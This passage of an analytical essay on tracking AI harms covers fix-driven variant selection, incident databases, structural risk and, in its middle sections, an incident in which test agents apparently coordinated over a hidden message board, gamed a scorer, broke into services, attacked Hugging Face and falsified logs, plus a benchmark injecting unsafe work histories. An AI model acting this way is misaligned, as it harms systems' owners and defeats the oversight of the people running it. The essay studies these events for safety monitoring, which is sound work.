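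If nobody copied successes, the mix would stay at 99 to 1 and the total at 555. The fix works equally well throughout, so all of the rebound comes from the change in what people try.

One alternative fix stops 99% of A, the common form, but no more of B than before. Another still stops 95% of A, and it stops 90% of B.

| Fix | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of A, 40% of B | 555 | 1,095 | 3,759 | 6,000 |
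| 99% of A, 40% of B | 159 | 2,326 | 5,842 | 6,000 |
| 95% of A, 90% of B | 505 | 510 | 519 | 1,000 |

After one period the stricter fix looks by far the best, but over three periods it allows more harm than the original. It nearly eliminates A, so people have hardly anything to copy except B. The long-run figure depends only on the fix's coverage of the form it handles worst, which is another reason to test fixes on families of variants that their designers held out.

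In the model, people make 10,000 attempts per period even when only 159 succeed. In practice many would give up, which would reduce the harm. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone invents a form C, which could add to it. A team could test whether something like this is happening in practice by checking whether the form that grew is the one the fix covers less well, and whether it also grew where the fix was never introduced. If B rose just as fast on a platform with no filter, the filter probably did not cause the rise.

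### The Hugging Face incident

Copying can also happen between AI agents. The main case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of a joint effort to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

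OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an earlier form of the board. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another as files in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. After agents broke into the service and caused an outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential, closed the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. It finished this work on 6 July, and on 8 July agents began writing their messages in directory names instead.

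OpenAI made its changes in response to the break-in, and the people leading that response did not yet recognise that there was a message board, so the new method may not be a variant escaping a fix, though it looks like one. Inheritance is a more plausible parallel. The agents that found the new method ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced improvised communication of this kind. The habit may therefore have survived in the model's weights after the earlier channel was gone.

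There is also some evidence of contagion. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release data. A second agent reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds then turned to the same approach. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period quickly joined the attack.

The rival explanation is that the agents behaved alike because they were similar and in the same situation, as when people fall ill after drinking from the same well. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part. About 95% of the attackers ran on a single internal model, whose training had increasingly rewarded probing its surroundings for unintended tools. The growth in numbers is also ambiguous, because OpenAI launched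 more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

The agents may have shared the board's location through a hidden channel, found it independently, or been led to it by inputs they had in common. Wijk and colleagues describe a fairly simple route, in which agents looking for a way to cheat turned to the shared package service and noticed traces of other agents' requests there.

Common causes probably explain why so many agents arrived at the board, but contagion seems to better explain why hundreds took up one particular technique soon after another agent posted it. The 90% figure covers only agents that had already reached the board, so it is not the chance that any agent would join an attack after hearing of one. Many runs, including those of all the coordinators the investigators identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July, so the attack did not end through anything like recovery. OpenAI did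 not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

### The epidemic account of agent failures

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general explanation for incidents like this one. In this account, an "accidental mutation" occurs when an agent departs from its instructions without any example to follow. Contagion occurs when a second agent receives the first one's plan and acts on it. Recovery occurs when an affected agent corrects itself, although the paper's mathematical model also counts agents as recovered when somebody isolates or resets them. The central claim is that an agent that almost never invents a harmful plan may readily continue one it receives. If that is right, a low failure rate in ordinary tests is weak evidence of how a connected group of agents will behave.

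RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark built to test the claim, has 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds and medical communication. Each offers the agent one harmful action and one safe one. Every agent faced each scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request for the harmful action, and a job already under way. For the third form, a Qwen model with weakened refusals produced a work history that ended in a harmful command, ready to run but not yet executed. The tested agent received this history as its own preceding work, with the message "Continue". Harm was counted only if a protected log showed that the tested agent then carried out the harmful action.

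| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Unsafe history injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm rates were 0 to 5% on normal tasks and 40 to 95% after an injected history. The 95% figure is the least informative because it comes from Qwen, the same weakened model that wrote the histories, which nearly always complied with the direct request too. The results for the other three models are more informative because the history raised their harm rates by 30 to 45 percentage points over a plain request for the same harm. But each figure comes from a single run of 20 scenarios, and the increase for GLM-5.3-Flash reflects only eight scenarios that changed, seven toward harm and one away from it.

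Whether the model does harm seems to depend largely on the unexecuted command at the end of the history. When Wu and colleagues cut the history to a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm. With the full history, its harm rate was 85%. This complicates the comparison with the Hugging Face case, where agents read messages from other agents rather than finding an unexecuted command in their own history. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also never completed the safe action in the 60 shortened runs. It ran out of time in 22 and left the matter unresolved in 38, so the absence of harm does not amount to recovery.

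The researchers separately looked for paths along which a plan could travel. They examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. In one, mini-SWE-agent, two supposedly separate containers could exchange data under the default settings. The researchers ran this check without an AI model and supplied the address themselves, so it doesn't show that an agent would find the path.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often agents go wrong on their own, and that a result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. They also acknowledge that they did not observe one agent passing a plan to a second that then passed it to a third, so they have not shown a self-sustaining outbreak. The injected histories were synthetic, and they note that natural ones might be more or less persuasive.

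In the simplest version of the model, R is the number of other agents that an affected agent reaches before it stops, multiplied by the probability that each adopts the plan. If it reaches three others and each adopts the plan with probability 0.4, R is 1.2, so 100 affected agents lead to 120 more, and those lead to another 144. If a network restriction cuts the contacts to two, R falls to 0.8, and 100 affected agents lead to 80 more and then 64. At that rate, a single failure would affect five agents on average, counting the first. But if the probability of adoption were 0.85, R would be 1.7 even with two contacts, and the plan would keep spreading more widely despite the restriction.

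The contact numbers are invented, and a benchmark score serves as the other value only for illustration. Wu and colleagues warn that a test of a single step cannot determine R, since agents may contact the same partners repeatedly or fail for a shared reason. Whatever the values, the arithmetic shows that training agents to go wrong less often reduces the number of outbreaks that start but does not change R.

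### The chance of a first failure, and the time to recover

How many outbreaks start is a matter of ordinary probability. If failures happen independently at an average rate of λ per unit of time, the chance of at least one during a period T is

P = 1 − exp(−λT).

The second term, exp(−λT), is the chance of getting through the whole period without a failure. The full formula is the cumulative hazard formula for a constant hazard rate, λ. At a rate of 0.02 per month, P is 21% after one year, 51% after three and 70% after five. Wu and colleagues do nearly the same calculation with decisions in place of months. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong at each decision, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 10,000 decisions, 63% after 100,000 and nearly 100% after a million.

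Treating failures as independent is a strong assumption when many agents run on the same model. If the agents tend to fail together, then at the same average failure rate there will be more periods without failures, and more failures at once when they do occur.

The formula suits a harm that has not happened yet. It is little use for one that already recurs, because P soon gets so close to 1 that it no longer separates a bad situation from a worse one. Over a year, P is practically 100% at either four or eight incidents a month. The expected number of incidents, λT, is a better measure to follow because it is 48 at the lower rate and 96 at the higher one.

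An informal forum post, *AI Evolution, Catastrophic Variants, and Cyclical Control*, uses the same formula for the emergence of dangerous AI variants and adds a recovery rate, μ, for the ability to regain control. It claims that stability requires μ to be at least λ. This condition sounds reasonable but does not follow from the quantities the post defines.

The simplest model with these two rates has two states, working and failing. A working system fails at rate λ, and a failing one recovers at rate μ. In the long run, moves in each direction must balance. If f is the share of time spent failing, then (1 − f)λ = fμ, and therefore

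f = λ/(λ + μ).

Suppose a system fails on average once per year of working time. It spends 52.6% of its time in failure if its recovery rate μ is 0.9 per year, 50% if μ is 1, and 47.6% if μ is 1.1, so there is no sharp change where the failure and recovery rates are equal. A system that just meets the post's condition is in failure about half the time, which few people would call stable. If recovery takes one month on average (μ = 12), the share drops to 7.7%, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the failures are.

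Other models do have thresholds. If one team repairs failures one at a time, the backlog grows without limit once failures arrive faster than the team can repair them. In an epidemic, the threshold is at R = 1, where each affected agent produces on average one more before it stops. The post's condition would make sense in the first model, and something close to it would make sense in the second, but the post's own model has neither a queue nor contagion. This part of the framing is misleading as it stands, though the post includes a question to readers about whether it is useful or misleading.

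### Where the comparison breaks down

AI harms have no genome. Laboratories can identify a virus as subclade K by its mutations, and they can compare sequences to work out which virus descended from which. A scam script has no comparable marker, because someone can rewrite every sentence and keep the trick, and two people can arrive at the same wording independently. Model weights are the closest thing to a genome, but in the epidemic account the harmful plan passes through text while the weights stay the same. Tracing ancestry therefore usually requires records of who copied what, so Gong and colleagues call for provenance records and independent tests of descendant systems.

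People also design variants on purpose. Influenza changes through intermediate forms, each of which has to be able to infect somebody. An attacker who reads a patch can skip the intermediate forms and write an exploit for the one case the patch missed, as happened in the experiment by Heldt and colleagues. Agents can also plan. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent assigned others to work on several ways of deceiving the scorer at the same time. Past rates of change are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the next variant will appear. However, attackers, unlike influenza, can also stop because they lose interest, run out of money or go to prison.

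The largest practical difference may be that a provider can change every copy of its system at once, except for models that people have downloaded. No health authority can give a whole population the same antibodies overnight, but OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update from everyone in about a day. After the July incident, OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in production can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A central change like that could stop a harm without resistance having to build up agent by agent. However, a bad update also reaches everyone, and all copies share the same weaknesses.

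Finally, AI systems leave logs, which pathogens do not. An epidemiologist has to reconstruct an outbreak from interviews and samples, and rarely learns exactly who infected whom. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and could trace individual messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Researchers could use such data to test directly for contagion by comparing agents that had seen a technique with otherwise similar agents that had not.

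The logs also have problems. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions, apparently in small tests. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. Above all, the records belonged to OpenAI, and outsiders needed an invitation to see them.

### Mechanism and vocabulary

Selection operates wherever a harm has variants, a fix covers some of them better than others, and people copy what works. Whether it drives a particular harm has to be measured, and none of the studies discussed here has done so over successive fixes. Contagion is a plausible mechanism for agents that can read one another's output. The benchmark supports the adoption step and the Hugging Face records provide suggestive evidence of spread, but nobody has yet estimated the reproduction number, R, for a group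 of agents in use. R would be close to meaningless for deepfake fraud, because people can seldom tell which scam gave rise to which.

Reservoirs also belong with the mechanisms, because a source that a fix can't reach has the same effect in both settings. "Mutation" is mostly a label. It describes the appearance of new forms but doesn't predict how often they will appear, and it wrongly suggests that designed variants are random. "Drift" and "shift" are likewise convenient names for gradual and abrupt change. In influenza they refer to different physical events, and a virologist who knows which one has occurred can estimate roughly how much immunity people still have. A new chatbot feature is a bigger change than a reworded prompt, but calling the first a shift and the second drift doesn't help anyone predict whether last year's filter will work. Names for phases, such as "endemic", are also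 descriptive, since a count can hold steady for many reasons.

The hazard formula applies to light bulbs as well as viruses, and it neither comes from biology nor depends on it. A monitoring team can use the formula, count variants and track their shares over time without settling whether AI harms evolve. The team needs the claim that they evolve only to predict that a fix will make a variant it doesn't cover grow, or that one agent's failure will produce others. In both cases, the team should first look for evidence of copying.

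## What can incident databases measure, and what do they miss?

Tracking a type of harm as it changes form requires records of individual events. For most AI harms, the only public records are in incident databases, which draw mainly on news reports. The entries contain a lot of useful detail, but their number is a poor measure of how often a harm occurs.

### How the two main databases work

Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors decide which incident each report belongs to. The editors use news stories, legal allegations and other public disclosures. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, put its size at more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. In September 2026, the newest incident was numbered 1697 and the newest report 7977, though these are serial numbers, not exact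 counts. Some of the growth comes from old events. One entry added that month concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, a case that a local television station had covered in October 2022.

Separate teams then label the incidents. CSET's scheme distinguishes tangible harms, such as injuries, from intangible ones. Another scheme records what a system was for, how it worked and what probably went wrong. In 2024, CSET's scheme covered 214 incidents and the other covered 188, so each left out most of the database. Paeth and colleagues say that CSET reduced disagreement between its annotators by refining the definitions, but could not eliminate it.

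The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Users can filter the results by severity and type of harm. AIM also covers hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm but have not yet done so.

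AIM collects incidents automatically, so it has more entries, but they are checked less. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) left AIM out of their study of 499 incidents, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, for this reason and because AIM defines incidents more broadly. The OECD also changed AIM's method in November 2024, so a jump in the series around that date could come from the change. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method separately.

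In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIID and AIM with AIAAIC, a third, hand-curated repository. They removed AIM reports in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, and merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 6,129 from AIM and 2,872 from the other two.

### Three quantities in one count

The number of entries depends on the exposure, the harm rate, and the chance that somebody reports and records a harmful event:

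entries = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded.

The following numbers, for an imaginary driverless taxi service, are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harmful events per million trips | 5 | 4 |
| Harmful events | 50 | 80 |
| Chance of being recorded | 20% | 25% |
| Database entries | 10 | 20 |

The number of database entries doubles, although the service has become a fifth safer per trip. Harmful events still rise from 50 to 80 because people take twice as many trips. The database gives neither the harm rate per trip, which a regulator would use to judge the technology, nor the total number of harmful events, which a hospital would need to plan for casualties.

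Dividing by exposure is an improvement, but in this example it gives one entry per million trips in both years. To see that the service had become safer, you would also need to know that the chance of an incident being recorded had risen from 20% to 25%. A database built from news stories can't provide those percentages because it doesn't contain unreported incidents.

The chance that an event has been recorded also depends on how long ago it happened. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents the gap was 485 days or more. Counts for recent months therefore tend to be too low.

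The OECD notes that incidents involving generative AI have grown rapidly in AIM since November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Use of such systems grew after that, and journalists' interest in them presumably did too, so reported incidents could have risen whether the rate of harm went up, went down or stayed the same. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This removes growth that affects all themes equally, but a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. For example, if health stories go from 10 in 100 to 15 in 300, their share halves while their number rises by half.

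### A test against mandatory records

Researchers can rarely check a count based on news stories, because the true number of events is usually unknown. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Any company testing them on public roads must report each collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also file yearly mileage figures. Abraham and colleagues compared AIID's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, which span July 2014 to February 2025, with the DMV's collision reports from January 2019 onward, where the two series overlap.

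During the overlap, AIID had 0 to 4 incidents a month and the DMV had 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Because news coverage can lag behind events, the researchers also shifted the two series against each other by up to six months in either direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with AIID two months behind, and none was statistically significant.

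They then used the same rules to assign each month in both series to one of six phases, such as "rare" or "endemic". The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

The researchers also ran an algorithm that finds dates when the average level of a series shifts. It found five shifts in the DMV data and three in AIID, but only those of February 2021 and November 2024 appeared in both. The shifts in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023 appeared only in the DMV data, and the one in October 2022 appeared only in AIID.

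In October 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in the DMV records then fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. A monitor relying on AIID would have missed this fall, because AIID's average for autonomous vehicles was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the increase was not statistically significant.

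Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. The AIID series covers more than Californian collisions, including a wildfire case involving the navigation app Waze and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its cars could do. The series is also sparse, with no incidents in 57% of months since 2014. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and each has an independent 6% chance of entering a database. The expected correlation between collisions and entries would be only about 0.37, even though the database would be an unbiased sample. The observed correlation is lower still, but there was no reason to expect one close to 1.

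Months with no recorded incidents also lower the phase agreement. The rules put 46 AIID months in a phase reserved for such months, but they put no DMV months there, so these 46 could not agree. In the remaining 39 months, the published percentages imply 13 agreements, where chance would give about eight. This agreement is still weak, though stronger than a kappa of 0.062 suggests. The exact figures are slightly doubtful because the paper reports 85 months of overlap, while January 2019 to February 2025 contains only 74.

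Abraham and colleagues had monthly mileage data for December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. AIID had 39 incidents for those months, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, a large improvement over four years if real, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). With no underlying trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

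The researchers take the decline in the rate as a sign that the incidents reflect more driving rather than greater risk. However, the raw count was roughly flat in this period, so there was no rise to explain. The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California. Because the incidents come from AIID rather than the DMV, the rate still depends on how likely an incident is to be recorded. It would also have fallen if journalists had lost interest in minor crashes.

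### Can experts see what the statistics miss?

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the field can learn more from the same entries. They write in their conference abstract that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". They did this reading themselves, setting aside Tesla incidents because a human driver supervises those cars, and concentrating on California. They identified three turning points in the remaining reports: Waymo's first collision there in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that revealed a second large deployment, and the pedestrian accident in October 2023 that ended that deployment.

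The paper says that these events identify two of the most important changes in the DMV data. It doesn't specify which two, but they are most likely December 2021 and August 2023. If so, the reading was six months late for one and two months late for the other. The paper has no rule for how close a date must be to count as a match, so it is hard to say how much better the reading did than the algorithm.

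The Cruise case isn't a fair test of whether experts could identify such dates for an unfamiliar harm. Cruise's rise and fall was one of the best-known stories in the industry, and anyone who remembered it could have named the dates without opening AIID. The researchers also had the DMV results in the same paper. They say they deliberately avoided using company safety reports, but people can't set aside what they already know about the outcome. The experts also worked with a better selection of incidents than the algorithm, whose data included Tesla and places outside California. Some of the apparent benefit of expertise may therefore come from filtering, which a programmer could do before running the statistics.

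The researchers also assume that companies with a stable deployment rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents must come mostly from changes in mileage. This is plausible for robotaxis, but whether a system has become more dangerous is usually what a monitor wants to find out. The paper acknowledges that its experts identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

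A better test would use several experts and a field whose mandatory records they had never seen. Using only the incident reports, they would write down when they thought conditions had changed and commit to a margin of error before anyone opened the official data. Researchers would then check the experts' dates against that data, along with dates from an algorithm using the same filtered reports and dates chosen at random. If the experts' dates were the most accurate, that would be good evidence for the claim.

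### What one entry stands for

AIID has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues use it to illustrate how hard it can be to define the boundaries of an incident. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could reasonably create one entry for the whole scandal or one for every family.

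The database divides other incidents more finely. The Kansas lieutenant has his own entry, and so does a California officer who used the same company's plate readers to track a woman and her partners. One entry describes Uber test cars running red lights and another covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, but each entry adds one to a simple count.

Severity labels could help if they measured how badly people were harmed. Abraham and colleagues weighted the autonomous-vehicle incidents by severity using a field that rates national-security impact. None of the 75 incidents received the top rating, even though some were crashes that killed people.

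Journalists often combine several cases in one story about a trend. If those cases already have entries and an editor adds another for the trend, the database counts them twice, as can happen with the "Quantum AI" investment scheme and its individual advertisements. If the story is the only source, a single entry may represent a dozen events. Automatic grouping of articles can cause both overcounting and undercounting, and anyone who adds up several databases without removing duplicates will count the best-publicised events most often.

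Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident, so a famous case isn't counted again each time it returns to court. The rule works less well for harms that recur in changing forms, because a disinformation campaign that moves between platforms and countries for three years may still count as one incident. Paeth and colleagues describe AIID's compromise for Russian campaigns, in which a well-documented deepfake of Olena Zelenska has its own entry and other entries cover the broader operations. This gives readers both the details and the context, but adding the entries together would produce a misleading count.

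Counting incidents by when they were reported instead of when they happened can reverse a trend. Abraham and colleagues report that autonomous-vehicle incidents had appeared to decline when counted by report date. When they used the date of each incident instead, the expected number rose by about 44% every 37 months.

### Which harms get recorded?

Li and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sensational or easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonations, and to under-represent problems from the design and testing of AI systems, which companies have little reason to publicise. People also hide some uses of AI, such as unauthorised chatbot use by students or employees. Of their 499 incidents, malicious use was a cause in 198 and the resource demands of AI in three. These counts are not a reliable measure of how common each problem is, because a fake video of a celebrity is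 more newsworthy than a data centre's electricity use.

Incident databases can also miss harms that build up slowly, because AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event. A gradual loss of critical thinking or of work for human artists may never produce anything to record. AIID does accept some harms to society. One entry concerns YouTube allegedly recommending election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify any one person whom those recommendations injured, and Paeth and colleagues consider such incidents among the hardest to compare with others.

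Media coverage also favours large companies in English-speaking countries, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious actors or misuse, the researchers could not identify any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system. A ranking of companies by number of incidents would leave out these cases, which include much of the deepfake fraud.

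Companies' disclosures might fill some of these gaps. Firms that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filings from both before and after the event. They used language models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, and compared samples with a human coder's labels. For each incident, they then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

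For half of the incidents, the company involved had not disclosed the type of risk in its filings, either before or afterwards. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the paper calls social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. Alphabet, for instance, had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

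Broad matching could make disclosure look better than it is, since a company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so chance can't explain why companies almost never disclosed social system harms beforehand. The researchers suggest that companies disclose harms when those harms can cost them money, though the study observed only the disclosures, not the costs.

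Filings therefore don't correct the bias in news coverage, and they are also biased toward risks to the company. They list types of risk but don't count events. A new warning also doesn't mean that a harm has begun or become more common. Of the 972 times that a company began disclosing a type of risk, only 6% came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most of the 972 came after ChatGPT's release, when many companies added AI risks at about the same time.

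These figures cover an unrepresentative group of incidents. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 behind these figures, because many malicious use cases have no identifiable company. The smaller group also excludes private firms such as OpenAI, although the researchers link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the filings except Alphabet.

### What incident records can establish

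An incident database can provide a lower bound on the number of harms once someone has removed duplicates and checked the claims, since entries may rest on allegations. If investigators confirm 40 separate frauds, at least 40 took place, however many others went unreported. When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case, which is reasonable for listing possible harms but would overstate a count of actual ones.

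A lower bound on the number of incidents is useful for tracking harms that return after a fix. One confirmed case after the fix shows that it did not fully work, and the report may show which variant got through. An absence of new cases is much weaker evidence that the fix worked, because the harm may have changed form.

Reports can also explain how a harm happened, which a count of incidents can't show. In cases where lawyers presented AI-generated falsehoods in court, Li and colleagues found that the system had invented something and its user hadn't checked it. Either a more accurate system or a more careful lawyer could have prevented the harm. Causes are often uncertain, though, and researchers using one of the classification schemes for AIID mark each cause as either known or merely possible. Paeth and colleagues warn that some facts will stay missing even where the law requires reports,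 because a company may not have kept the logs or somebody may have destroyed them.

Incident records are perhaps most valuable for noticing new harms. While reading their 499 incidents, Li and colleagues found a harm that was missing from the lists they had started with. Magazines were receiving so many poor AI-generated submissions that editors could not cope, and some closed their online submission portals. In September 2026, AIID added a case in which an AI note-taking tool reportedly put a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use in an Australian patient's medical record. One case can't show how often such tools make this error, but clinics that use them can now check for it.

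## What does a structural measure of risk add?

Incident records describe harm that somebody has already noticed. A structural measure adds information about the conditions that make harm more or less likely, such as how much it costs to clone a voice or how many hospitals rely on the same AI model. Tracking these conditions could help with harms that recur in changing forms, because the conditions may persist when one variant replaces another. But a condition is only worth tracking if it affects how much harm occurs, and that effect is often hard to establish.

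### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, many people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes. One example is a fatal crash in 2018 involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit, and better vision software would not have removed either pressure.

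In many situations, the risk stays much the same even if one person behaves differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide. Deepfake fraud seems similar, since arresting one gang leaves the tools and potential victims available to the next. AI can also change people's incentives without malfunctioning. If it helped states find each other's nuclear missiles, a frightened government might strike first, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons.

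Later writers have used the term "structural risk" in different ways. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) applies it to risks from interactions within a surrounding system, including the rules that shape people's incentives. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, claims that most existential risk from AI is structural. Another post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats structure mainly as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. In a later comment, the post's writer calls the abstraction mostly unnecessary, arguing that harm usually comes from some mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

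For monitoring, it is enough to define *structural risk* narrowly, as risk that comes from incentives, deployment conditions and interactions among actors, and so persists after any one cause is removed.

### Structural causes do not require structural measures

Whether a harm has structural causes is a separate question from whether we should measure its risk by conditions or events. The Uber crash had a structural cause, but anyone can count crashes. An ordinary programming error in the redis-py library caused the ChatGPT data leak, but a researcher could have measured a condition by counting the servers running the faulty version.

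People can confuse a cause of harm with its probability because both are called "risk". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that the word can mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. Insufficient testing is a risk in the causal sense, but knowing that a company tests too little doesn't tell you how likely its product is to hurt someone.

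The case for measuring conditions is therefore practical. It is strong when events are rare or hidden, or when the first event would be a disaster, but weak when someone can count the events reliably, as California's regulator can with collisions involving self-driving test cars.

### Causes of cases and causes of rates

Epidemiologists have a more developed argument for studying conditions. Geoffrey Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) distinguishes why one person falls ill from why a population has the rate of illness it does. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would find only differences in susceptibility and would conclude that it was a genetic disease. They would miss that smoking caused the high rate because there would be no non-smokers to compare.

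Something similar could happen with biased hiring. Suppose every large employer screened applicants with the same model, and the model gave lower ratings to people who wrote in African American English. A comparison between employers would show no difference. A comparison between successful and rejected applicants would show a difference in how they wrote, which could be mistaken for a fault in the rejected applicants. To see the model's effect, researchers would need data from employers that did not use it or from before it was introduced. With AI, they can also run an experiment by changing only the dialect of a text, as the dialect studies did.

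Rose also observed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. In his data on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the births and about half of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had only 13% of the cases. A bank that protected only its most vulnerable customers from deepfake fraud might likewise miss most victims. A delay on every large payment to a new recipient would cover everyone, but most customers would gain nothing and might resent the wait.

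### Why an association can outlast particular diseases

Rose's argument doesn't deal with what happens when one disease replaces another. Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, address this directly. They wanted to explain why poorer people still had worse health after medicine and sanitation had dealt with many of the diseases that used to kill them. Their argument has four premises:

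1. People can use money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections to avoid disease or limit its consequences.
2. These resources are useful against many diseases. In an example from Phelan and Link (2015), they help people to avoid areas with cholera, and also to eat well and get good treatment for heart disease.
3. Diseases, risks, knowledge and treatments keep changing.
4. After each change, the people with the most resources are best placed to protect themselves.

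Poverty and illness will therefore remain associated even if the diseases that connect them change completely. Link and Phelan call a social condition with this property a fundamental cause.

The theory explains why a reasonable prediction failed. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that lower-class Americans were no longer more likely to develop disease, because better sanitation and immunisation had removed most of the known reasons for the difference. But the association between class and disease persisted, and may have grown for some outcomes. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer people smoked more. The difference in smoking appeared during that decade, as evidence of its dangers spread and better-off people became more likely to quit.

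Link and Phelan also state that their theory would not apply if no new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments appeared, because the association between poverty and illness would then decline as people blocked each known route from one to the other. The third premise is therefore essential, and it is also the one that most resembles the case of a harm with changing variants.

### Testing the theory on deepfake fraud

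The third premise clearly holds for deepfake fraud, which has already taken several forms. The fourth is plausible because a large company will probably hear about a new scam sooner than a retired person living alone.

The first premise is more doubtful. Knowledge and connections probably protect people from fraud, but fraudsters, unlike cholera bacteria, can target people because they are rich. The callers who imitated Italy's defence minister, for example, chose business leaders. Researchers would also have to decide how to measure the harm, since wealthy victims may lose larger sums while poorer ones lose a larger share of their savings.

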